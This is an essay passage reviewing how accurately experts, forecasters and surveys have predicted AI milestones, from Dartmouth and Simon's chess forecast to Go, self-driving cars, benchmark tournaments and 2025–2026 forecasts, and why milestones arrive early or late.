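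The paper also mistakenly reported that experts gave much the same dates as everyone else. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The column recorded how each forecaster had justified the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Armstrong and Sotala had treated the 62 predictions with that entry as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Predictions by Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, appeared in both groups.

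Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by field. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his results:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

So the groups differ, but the table can't show which was more accurate. It also may not represent their fields well, since it includes only people who chose to publish a date. For example, most computer scientists in a survey from the early 1970s apparently thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, a much more cautious view than the famous predictions of the time.

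### Dartmouth, Dreyfus and Kurzweil

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes two cases in which credentials were a poor guide to accuracy. One was the 1955 proposal by four leading scientists, among them John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, for ten men to spend a summer at Dartmouth College working on artificial intelligence. The scientists expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. They had experience of building computers and programs, and their plan was careful and detailed, but the problems turned out to be far harder than they thought.

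Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, predicted that the field's early successes would give way to disappointment. He was right, and largely for the right reasons, including the difficulty of handling ambiguous language. But he was badly wrong to suggest that digital computers might be close to their limit. We can't estimate an error rate from two cases chosen for their fame, but they are a reason not to dismiss outsiders.

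Kurzweil's record is better documented. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made many predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues split into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments, working through the statements in random order. They were told to count a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011, which gave Kurzweil two extra years.

| Verdict | Share of assessments |
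|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 11% |

Counting predictions rated weakly true, Kurzweil was right 42% of the time. A second group of volunteers, working under looser conditions, was harsher and rated 57% of the predictions false or weakly false. In his own reviews, Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct in one and 127 of 147 in another. The book was divided into predictions differently for these counts, but that can hardly explain the difference between 42% and about 90%.

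Armstrong and colleagues call 42% impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many an ordinary engineer would have got right in 1999. Most of the predictions described things that would exist by 2009, so the errors were probably mostly about things that arrived later or not at all. Armstrong and colleagues advise trusting Kurzweil's extrapolations of computing trends more than his judgement, since his self-assessment suggests that he doesn't learn much from his misses.

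### Thirty-two tasks from the 2016 survey

AI Impacts' 2016 survey of researchers also covered narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. For each task, respondents gave the years by which it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In February 2023 an analyst at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, judged which of 32 tasks AI systems had publicly achieved. He allowed laboratories a year to build a system once a task became feasible, so he compared the results with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey.

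By his reckoning, the researchers had expected about nine tasks to be done by then, and ten were. The total hides large errors on individual tasks:

| | Achieved by February 2023 | Not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Median date had passed | Winning at poker; answering factual questions; sorting very long lists; grouping unfamiliar objects | Beating the best at *StarCraft*; winning at *Angry Birds*; learning Atari games in 20 minutes; folding laundry |
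| Median date still ahead | Writing Python code; answering open-ended questions; answering questions with no known answer; transcribing speech; making video from a photograph; explaining its moves in a game | 18 others, including translating as well as a bilingual person, running a 5 km race and writing a bestseller |

All four of the late tasks involve games or robots, and most of the early ones involve language. The analyst gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21 and took the result as modest evidence for trusting the researchers' other forecasts. If every forecast date had been one and a half times as far away, the score would have been 0.26. Always giving a probability of 50% would have scored 0.25.

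The researchers' score of 0.21 barely beats a tougher baseline. Giving all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which matches the nine the researchers expected to happen, would have scored 0.216, so they gained almost nothing by giving different tasks different chances. They did know something about the order of the tasks, because randomly swapping their forecasts between tasks worsens the score to about 0.27 on average. But they were too pessimistic about many of the later tasks. The scoring gives 24 tasks a 10% chance, and six of those, or 25%, had happened.

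The analyst rounded most probabilities down to the nearest one the researchers had stated, which he thought penalised them unfairly. The rounding seems to matter little, since interpolating between the dates in his table gives 0.22.

One person's rulings affect the score more. It was 0.19 until a commenter persuaded him to reverse two of them. One concerned *StarCraft*, where an AI system had beaten many professionals but had not clearly beaten the best player. He also had to decide whether a language model that writes a sorting program had been "given" only a description of the task, when it had been trained on many such programs. His 90% range for the number of tasks achieved was 7 to 15.

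The same commenter doubted that the researchers had been more than lucky. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, he noted, respondents still put several tasks about five years away. ChatGPT did some of them within months, and AI systems had clearly achieved at least one before the survey began. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the 2022 survey repeated the 2016 questions word for word, but only about 6% of its participants had taken part in 2016. It is more likely that few respondents in either year had studied the individual tasks closely than that the 2022 group were worse forecasters.

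### The mathematics that arrived three years early

Language models caused a much larger surprise in 2022. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts of AI progress from users of Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Two questions were about MATH and MMLU, which are benchmarks, or standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. MATH consists of hard high-school mathematics problems, and MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects.

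| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57% | 68% |

The best system had scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest began. The forecasters expected a score of about 52% in 2025, so the result came three years early. Steinhardt had thought even their forecasts surprisingly bold. The forecasters had considered the scores reached on both benchmarks very unlikely. They did better on two questions about recognising images and video, where the results were somewhat surprising but well within what they had thought possible.

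In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's review of the contest, one participant complained that Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty he could express. He thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU forecast would have covered the result if the software had allowed a wider range. But he was 90% sure that the MATH score would still have been above his 95th percentile.

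Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for the following summer. The 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither surprised him. *AI forecasting two years in* compared his forecasts with those from Hypermind, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, and concluded that the experts had done fairly well this time. This suggests that at least some people could adjust quickly after one large miss.

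### Gold at the Olympiad

The tournament's forecasts of longer-term progress did much worse. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks and competitions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025) reports the probabilities participants had given to the actual outcomes.

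| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters on all four. But across all the questions that had resolved, which also covered weapons, energy and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public.

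Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two very simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These methods had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts helped a lot. The medians probably did slightly better than assuming no change, but no better than extending the trend.

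The participants underestimated AI but overestimated two other new technologies, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

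### Metaculus against a constant guess

Metaculus's AI questions cover much more than test scores, so they should show whether forecasters underestimated all AI progress. In 2019 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned a series of these questions, with prizes for accuracy. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

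He found no overall bias across the 69. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance. When they overestimated something, they were often far off.

This could mean that AI systems improve on tests faster than they affect the world. Prieto warns against relying on this explanation, because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. For example, the questions on computing power covered the world's fastest supercomputers, many of which run scientific simulations. The number of papers published in six months also depends on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so they cover little of the period when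 companies have spent the most on AI.

The forecasts were also not very accurate. About 70% of them did better than spreading the probability evenly over the range of possible answers, which is a low standard. Their average score was well below Metaculus's average for questions of this type, despite the prizes. Forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead, and forecasts were no better on questions with more forecasters.

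An outside analysis calculated a Brier score of 0.237 for the Metaculus community on yes-or-no questions about AI, barely better than the 0.25 that results from always saying 50%. In May 2023 Metaculus replied that the analysis covered only a small sample of its questions. The score for all 64 of its resolved yes-or-no questions on AI was 0.207.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every question | 0.25 |
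| Metaculus community, small sample of AI questions | 0.237 |
| 30% for every question, if 30% end in yes | 0.21 |
| Metaculus community, all 64 AI questions | 0.207 |

The third row is an original calculation based on Metaculus's report that about 70% of the questions in its main feed end in no. If the same is true of its AI questions, someone who answered 30% to every one would have scored 0.21. Metaculus describes its forecasts as "robustly" better than naive baselines. That is fair if the baseline is 50%, but the forecasts did only slightly better than a constant 30% would have.

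A score near 0.21 can still come from good forecasting on hard questions, because a forecaster who correctly gives each event a 30% chance will also average 0.21. Sixty-four questions are too few to distinguish such skill from a habit of answering "probably not".

*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) used forecasts from early in each question's life, so that answers given once the outcome was obvious couldn't improve the score. According to Prieto, it found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The MATH result a year later suggested that they had expected slower progress than occurred.

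### A good year for forecasters

Forecasters were much more accurate about benchmarks in 2025. The AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Half of those who answered expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, far earlier than most researchers did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

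| Measure | At the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
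| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were close on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some participants also gave 80% ranges, which should contain the result four times out of five. The ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average for the benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

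The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect across the whole survey, but partly because it combined forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. The median was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. In June 2026, FrontierMath's developers released a corrected version of the test after finding errors in 42% of the questions.

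SWE-bench Verified may have been unfair to the forecasters. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores near 80%, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% were faulty. But a later audit by OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct answers. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved everything else correctly would score about 84%, so a forecast of 88% was close to the highest score an honest solver could get. (Models had also seen some of the problems during training, which could help them pass a faulty test.)

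Forecasters were furthest off on revenue, which they underestimated, contrary to the idea that they overestimate AI's effects outside the laboratory. The survey gave participants an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Most participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19 billion from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion. The companies' revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, to about $31 billion.

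Forecasts of AI's dangers were mixed in accuracy. Participants gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous behaviour and 30% for weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26. OpenAI stopped rating a fourth danger, persuasion, so nobody could score that forecast.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. Both groups can predict next year's scores correctly and still disagree about how much those scores matter.

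### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a more dramatic forecast published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve extremely quickly. Its authors later graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario described. At that rate, two years of the scenario would take about three.

This error is smaller than it may sound. Most critics objected to the scenario's later years, in which progress accelerates sharply, and grading a single year can't test those. The authors also graded their own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but their result was much less flattering.

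By 2026 some benchmark forecasts were too low again. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast a score of 14% for that year on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of them. *Hurtling through 2026*, one writer's mid-year check of his own forecasts, reported mixed results. He had expected an AI system to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and several got perfect scores in July. He did not expect one to produce an excellent ten-hour text adventure from a one-paragraph request, and none has so far.

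### Bets with a winner

Sceptics have mostly lost public bets on AI milestones. The AI researcher Paul Christiano and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI system was to reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it the higher chance, and an AI system did reach that level in time.

The outcome depended on how the bet was worded. Christiano would have won a bet on the sixth and hardest problem, which every AI system failed in 2025, though he would have lost the same bet a year later.

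In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet that image generators would soon be able to follow complicated descriptions. Within months he announced that he had won. He withdrew the claim when readers disputed his reading of the pictures, then made it again in 2025 with a newer model. The economist Bryan Caplan bet that AI systems wouldn't soon earn top marks on his exams, but GPT-4 then got an A on one.

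Such bets can't show how often forecasters in general underestimate AI progress, because people accept bets only when they think the other side is wrong, and these bets are memorable partly because the sceptics did badly. They are useful for testing the criteria, since the loser has a reason to dispute them. Kurzweil and Kapor's rules have not yet been tested in this way.

### How many surprises were there?

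The four outcomes from the 2022 tournament are the strongest evidence that forecasters have generally underestimated AI, but this evidence is weaker if the outcomes count as one surprise rather than four.

If each percentage in that table is the chance a group gave to a result at least as impressive as the real one, a well-calibrated group's percentages should be spread evenly between 0% and 100% over many questions and average about 50%. If the four questions were also independent, a well-calibrated group would average 9.7% or lower, as the superforecasters did, about once in a thousand times, and 24.6% or lower, as the experts did, about once in 25.

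But the questions weren't independent, because the same companies made the leading systems on all four tests and improvements in language models raised scores on all of them. If the four results always rose and fell together, they would amount to a single question, and the superforecasters' result would happen by chance about one time in ten and the experts' about one time in four. The actual correlation is somewhere between none and complete, so the superforecasters' underestimate probably wasn't just chance, but the experts' could have been.

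Statisticians have a simple formula for this loss of information. If every pair of questions has correlation ρ, the average of n results tells us as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors in four forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the four questions provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 would make the 69 questions in Prieto's analysis equivalent to fewer than nine. These correlations are hypothetical, since nobody has measured how strongly errors in AI forecasts are correlated. But according to Epoch AI, scores on the 2025 benchmarks were highly correlated across models, so the five results from that year may be equivalent to only two or three independent ones.

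Adding more forecasters doesn't solve this problem. The 421 people in the 2025 survey were all forecasting the same year, so a laboratory breakthrough that December would have made nearly all of them wrong. In the 2016 survey, anyone who foresaw powerful language models could have predicted at least four of the six early tasks, while other forecasters would probably have missed them all.

The evidence is somewhat stronger for a bias limited to certain kinds of task, because it comes from more than one group and more than one year. Researchers in 2016, Metaculus users from 2019 and the tournament's participants in 2022 all underestimated AI systems on some tasks with written answers. The researchers also overestimated robots and game-playing programs, and the Metaculus users overestimated computing power and paper counts. The 2025 results fit less well, since the median forecasts for benchmarks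 were nearly right and the forecast for revenue was far too low. A Turing test is conducted in writing, so it is closer to the tasks that AI systems managed earlier than forecast, but no benchmark in this record has a hostile judge who can keep changing the questions for two hours.

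## Why do AI milestones arrive earlier or later than forecast?

A computer beat the world chess champion thirty years later than was famously forecast. Researchers had mistaken early success on easy problems for a large part of the work. Another computer beat one of the best Go players eight years earlier than a leading developer of Go programs had guessed. In that case, a new method arrived together with far more computing power and a bigger team. Nobody can rerun history with one cause removed, so the evidence for some causes is much better than for others. A forecast can also miss because people disagree about what counts as success, or because nobody runs the test.

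### Chess took forty years instead of ten

In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. He had written the speech with his research partner, Allen Newell. They also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem and to write music that critics valued.

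Simon and Newell had little evidence and admitted it. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their warning that examples of successful programs were "still very few". One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another found proofs of theorems, one played decent checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. Simon and Newell saw these as the first products of heuristic search, a general method in which a program uses rules of thumb to examine only the promising options.

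Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later became a computer scientist, laughed at the forecast. In a recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, he says that Simon and Newell's program had never played a tournament game and showed serious weaknesses in the games it did play. Berliner wrote this after Simon's death in 2001, knowing how long chess had taken, but anyone could have checked in 1957 whether the program had played in tournaments.

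*Chess and Informatics* lists the later steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1960s | Programs first beat club players |
| 1978 | A program first beats a master in a single game |
| 1981 | A program first earns a master's rating |
| 1988 | Programs beat two grandmasters |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov |

At Simon's deadline in 1967, programs were at about the first of these levels. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes a "first-step fallacy", the belief that any success on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus used the term, and his brother compared the belief to thinking that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. The comparison is unfair for chess alone, because Newell and Simon's approach did lead to the goal, though they underestimated how long it would take. They were among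 the inventors of alpha-beta search, a way to skip moves that cannot affect the final choice, and Deep Blue still relied on it.

The chess forecast failed partly because the hardware of the time was too slow. Deep Blue won largely by examining enormous numbers of positions, which no computer of the 1960s was fast enough to do. *ComputerChess History* attributes the failure to the complexity of human thought and the difficulty of modelling it, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Deep Blue didn't model human thought.

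A forecaster who understood this could do much better. In 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, bet £500 that he would not lose a match to a computer within ten years. He won that bet and a second one covering a further five years, then published an article asking when "brute force" programs would beat Kasparov. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he says he named 1997 as the first year in which it would happen. This is Levy's own account, and he mentions that not all of his predictions came true. But he had asked about the method that eventually worked, and its progress was easier to measure.

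### Self-driving cars and rare situations

In September 2012 the governor of California signed a law allowing tests of self-driving cars. At the ceremony, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that people would be able to use such cars within five years, or by 2017, according to Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012).

Brin had impressive early evidence. MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012) reports Google's claim that its dozen cars had driven themselves more than 300,000 miles without an accident. But human drivers were ready to take over and may have prevented some accidents. The distance was also too short to reliably reveal rare problems. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million miles on average, a fleet has about a 74% chance of driving 300,000 miles without encountering it.

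Mitchell quotes two bolder forecasts for 2020, neither of which came true. One, from a 2016 headline, was that ten million self-driving cars would be on the road by then. The other was Elon Musk's 2019 promise that Tesla would have over a million within a year.

Driverless cars did eventually arrive, in a narrower form. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had opened driverless taxi rides to the public in 14 cities by September 2026. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026. Waymo had carried passengers on a smaller scale before 2024, so the size of Brin's error depends on how many people must be able to ride before his forecast counts as met. Waymo's taxis also work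 only within chosen areas, whereas Musk had promised a car that its owner could send anywhere.

At half a million rides a week, a problem that arises once in a million rides comes up every two weeks. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes two recent examples. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Similar incidents had happened in May, and California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zones and that no cars collided, but it stopped freeway rides in every market.

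This is direct evidence that unusual situations still limit the cars, but weaker evidence about why they missed 2017, because regulation and cost could also have delayed them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 1.5 million rides in California that September, but Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger. Any estimate of how much each cause contributed to the delay is a guess.

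Most adults also drive without much thought, which makes driving look easier than it is. Mitchell connects this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is easier to build a machine that does well on an intelligence test than one that perceives and moves like a one-year-old. The paradox fits cars and robots well. But in 2021 Mitchell also listed carrying on a conversation among the everyday skills that are hardest for machines, and four years later judges in five-minute Turing tests picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. So forecasters can't rely on the paradox to predict which milestones will be late.

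### Expert systems and the money that left

Expert systems, the rule-based programs whose failure Kapor cited in 2002, disappointed their investors for a similar reason. Human specialists supplied the rules, but they also used common sense in their own work without noticing it, so they never wrote it down. As Mitchell explains, the programs often could not cope with new situations. Their early successes came from problems that the rules happened to cover.

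The early successes had attracted a lot of money. In the early 1980s companies invested in expert systems, Japan launched a large project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, and the United States responded with its Strategic Computing Initiative. In 1984 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that in perhaps five years funding might collapse after self-driving vehicles failed to appear, and researchers might rename their projects to avoid association with AI. About five years later, an "AI winter" did begin. When Mitchell received her doctorate in 1990, someone advised her not to use the term "artificial intelligence" in job applications.

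*A brief history of AI* (2021) describes how the American and British governments reduced their support for university research after experts failed to deliver on exaggerated promises, starting the first AI winter, which lasted until the 1980s.

A forecaster who assumes steady investment will predict milestones too early if funding is cut. But it is hard to show that the cuts delayed any milestone, because funders withdrew partly because the methods weren't working. Neural networks are the best case for a delay. Critical reports had singled them out before the first winter, and they later became the basis of nearly every major advance in AI. Mitchell attributes their success since about 2010 to data from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. More funding in the 1970s might have produced the training methods sooner, but not the web or the chips. The cuts probably delayed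 the field by much less time than the winters lasted, though this is conjecture.

### Go came early

Go has far more possible positions than chess, so a program can't win by examining moves as Deep Blue did. *Notch one more for computers* recalls that two months after Deep Blue's victory, a New York Times article suggested Go might take a hundred years or more. People who worked on game-playing programs later gave much shorter estimates. The estimates below come from *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post with extracts from a Wired article, and from Brundage's March 2016 essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*.

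| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer | 2007 | About ten years | 2017 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, extending the trend in Go programs | 2011 | Four years | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom, author of the Go program Crazy Stone | 2014 | "Maybe ten years" | 2024 |
| Michael Bowling, author of a leading poker program | 2015 | At most five years | 2020 or earlier |

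In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Two months before the match, Google had written in *AlphaGo* (2016) that experts expected such a win to be at least ten years away. Brundage considers such claims arguably cherry-picked, because he knew of no rigorous survey of experts and some had expected an earlier date. The table supports him, since Coulom was off by eight years but two of the others were within a year.

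The best Go programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it. DeepMind combined this with two neural networks, one to suggest promising moves and one to estimate who was winning. It trained the system on a large collection of human games and on games the system played against itself. Even without the tree search, AlphaGo was stronger than every existing program that used it, which is good evidence that the new method mattered.

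But the largest version of AlphaGo also ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more computing power than anyone had reported using for Go. Brundage estimates that a version with 48 processors and one graphics chip was only slightly stronger than the best older programs. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two working on Go. Brundage concludes that nobody knows how much of the improvement would remain on equal hardware.

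The method was also less surprising than the result. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook’s AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine* describes a program that combined a neural network with search and beat Pachi, one of the best search-based programs, more than 95% of the time. In the comments on the May 2014 blog post with Coulom's guess, a reader asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning on Go, which is roughly what DeepMind did, but added that the approach wouldn't match the best existing programs.

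Hsu nearly got the date right but was wrong about the method. He favoured the alpha-beta search used in chess and speculated that Monte Carlo techniques would not play a significant role in a Go program that could beat the best humans. AlphaGo relied on those techniques. One accurate date is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understood the problem.

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish achievements that need only "grind", meaning hard work and resources, from those that need a new insight. Managers can often estimate grind quite well, but nobody can schedule an insight. AlphaGo needed both, and at least the grind was foreseeable. About a year before its success, game AI experts at a gathering generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go.

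### Faster growth in computing

The hardware behind AlphaGo was part of a wider trend. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the computing used in the largest AI training runs was growing about tenfold a year. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives the total increase as 300,000-fold in six years, doubling every 3.5 months.

Cheaper computing explains only a small part of this growth. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every 18 months, which is Kurzweil's long-run average, the same budget buys only 16 times as much after six years. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. A forecaster who followed the price of computing and assumed constant budgets would have missed most of the increase.

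It's less certain that forecasters actually made this mistake. Metaculus users *overestimated* growth in computing power, though their questions weren't about AI training runs.

A small calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose a task becomes possible once developers have 100 times as much effective computing as they have now. Since 2^6.64 is about 100, they need 6.64 doublings:

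years to wait = log₂(gain needed) / doublings per year

At one doubling a year the wait is 6.6 years, and at three a year it is 2.2.

| Doublings per year | Wait for a 100-fold gain | Wait for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (one every 18 months) | 10.0 years | 15.0 years |
| 1 | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 1.5 | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 3.4 (one every 3.5 months) | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |

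A forecaster who expects computing power to double once a year when it actually doubles 1.5 times a year will predict a date more than two years too late. Misjudging how much more computing is needed also matters, but less when growth is fast. Needing 1,000 times as much computing instead of 100 times adds five years at the slowest rate in the table and one year at the fastest.

Growth in computing can also slow before the milestone arrives. Carey argued in 2018 that training runs would soon become unaffordable if they kept growing so fast. If computing doubles three times in the first year and once a year after that, a 100-fold gain takes 4.6 years, about twice as long as it would at the early pace. The calculation also assumes that the task needs only more computing and that somebody knows how much, which nobody does for most milestones.

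### Published targets and better prompts

Progress on a task may speed up once a benchmark for it is published, because researchers then have a common score to beat. Forecasters who extrapolate from earlier, less determined attempts will then predict too late a date. This plausibly happened with MATH, where the scores expected for 2025 arrived in 2022, but better language models would have raised the scores anyway, so the benchmark's own effect is conjecture.

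Publishing a target doesn't help much if nobody with resources wants to reach it. The Loebner Prize attracted few entrants other than hobbyists. Go had been an attractive target for decades, but Go programs made their largest advance when a rich company assigned a big team to the problem.

Work aimed at a benchmark can also raise scores faster than it improves the underlying skill. By 2021 the best systems had beaten human scores on several tests of reading comprehension and question answering. Mitchell notes that the human scores typically came from online workers, and that many such tests let systems use statistical shortcuts, which are patterns in the data that lead to the right answer for the wrong reason. Systems can therefore reach the milestone "better than people at reading" early on a benchmark without having reached it elsewhere.

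Better prompting can sharply improve a model's results, as the persona prompt did for GPT-4.5. Because the model stayed the same, this is unusually clear evidence that prompting can make a milestone arrive early. A forecast extrapolated from GPT-4.5's win rate without the persona would have started far too low. It is unknown whether any published forecast failed for this reason, but low scores from a badly prompted model are a poor basis for predicting a date.

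### Disputes about whether a milestone has arrived

According to Gobet's obituary *Herbert A. Simon*, Simon was pleased about his forecast but disappointed that Deep Blue had won by brute force instead of heuristic search. In a 1957 speech, he and Newell had presented chess as one sign that machines would soon handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind. The chess forecast came true forty years later, but the machine that mastered chess could not handle most of those other problems.

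Some doubted that even the chess forecast had come true. In *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, written a few months after the match, Crocker (1997) argued that it would take a few more years. He wrote that IBM had built Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov, and that it would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of the world championship. Critics often tighten the criteria after a machine succeeds, but Crocker had a point, since Simon had said "champion". Companies are tempted to loosen the criteria instead, and Mitchell mentions attempts to redefine "full self-driving" so that existing cars would qualify.

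A forecast can also miss its date because nobody stages the event. The missed date alone doesn't show whether this happened or the programs lacked the ability. Simon's forecast failed in 1967 because chess programs weren't good enough. People kept playing against them, and even in 1978 Levy beat a leading program by 4.5 points to 1.5. By contrast, no program can now win the Loebner Prize's silver medal, however well it converses, because the contest has ended.

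When a milestone is late, the best evidence of the cause is how machines did on a similar test. If they failed that too, they probably lack the ability, but if they passed it easily, the delay is because nobody has organised the official test. Even when somebody runs the right test, the result is reported some time after machines gain the ability. For example, Jones and Bergen first reported LLaMa-3.1-405B's success eight months after the model's release.

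Waymo's suspension is a mixture of both. A bet that the public could take a driverless taxi on a Phoenix freeway in mid-November 2026 would have lost, even though Waymo had offered such rides earlier and California's ban did not apply in Arizona. The cars could drive on a freeway, but they weren't reliable enough around construction zones for the company to keep selling the rides.

### What forecasters get wrong

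After AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, Scientific American published the reaction of Jonathan Schaeffer, who designed the program that solved draughts. He recalled that Deep Blue's line of programs began regularly beating grandmasters in 1989 but took eight more years to beat Kasparov. He thought AlphaGo might reach the top within a year or two, but said he would bet on the human in the match that March. AlphaGo won that match, about five months after beating Fan Hui.

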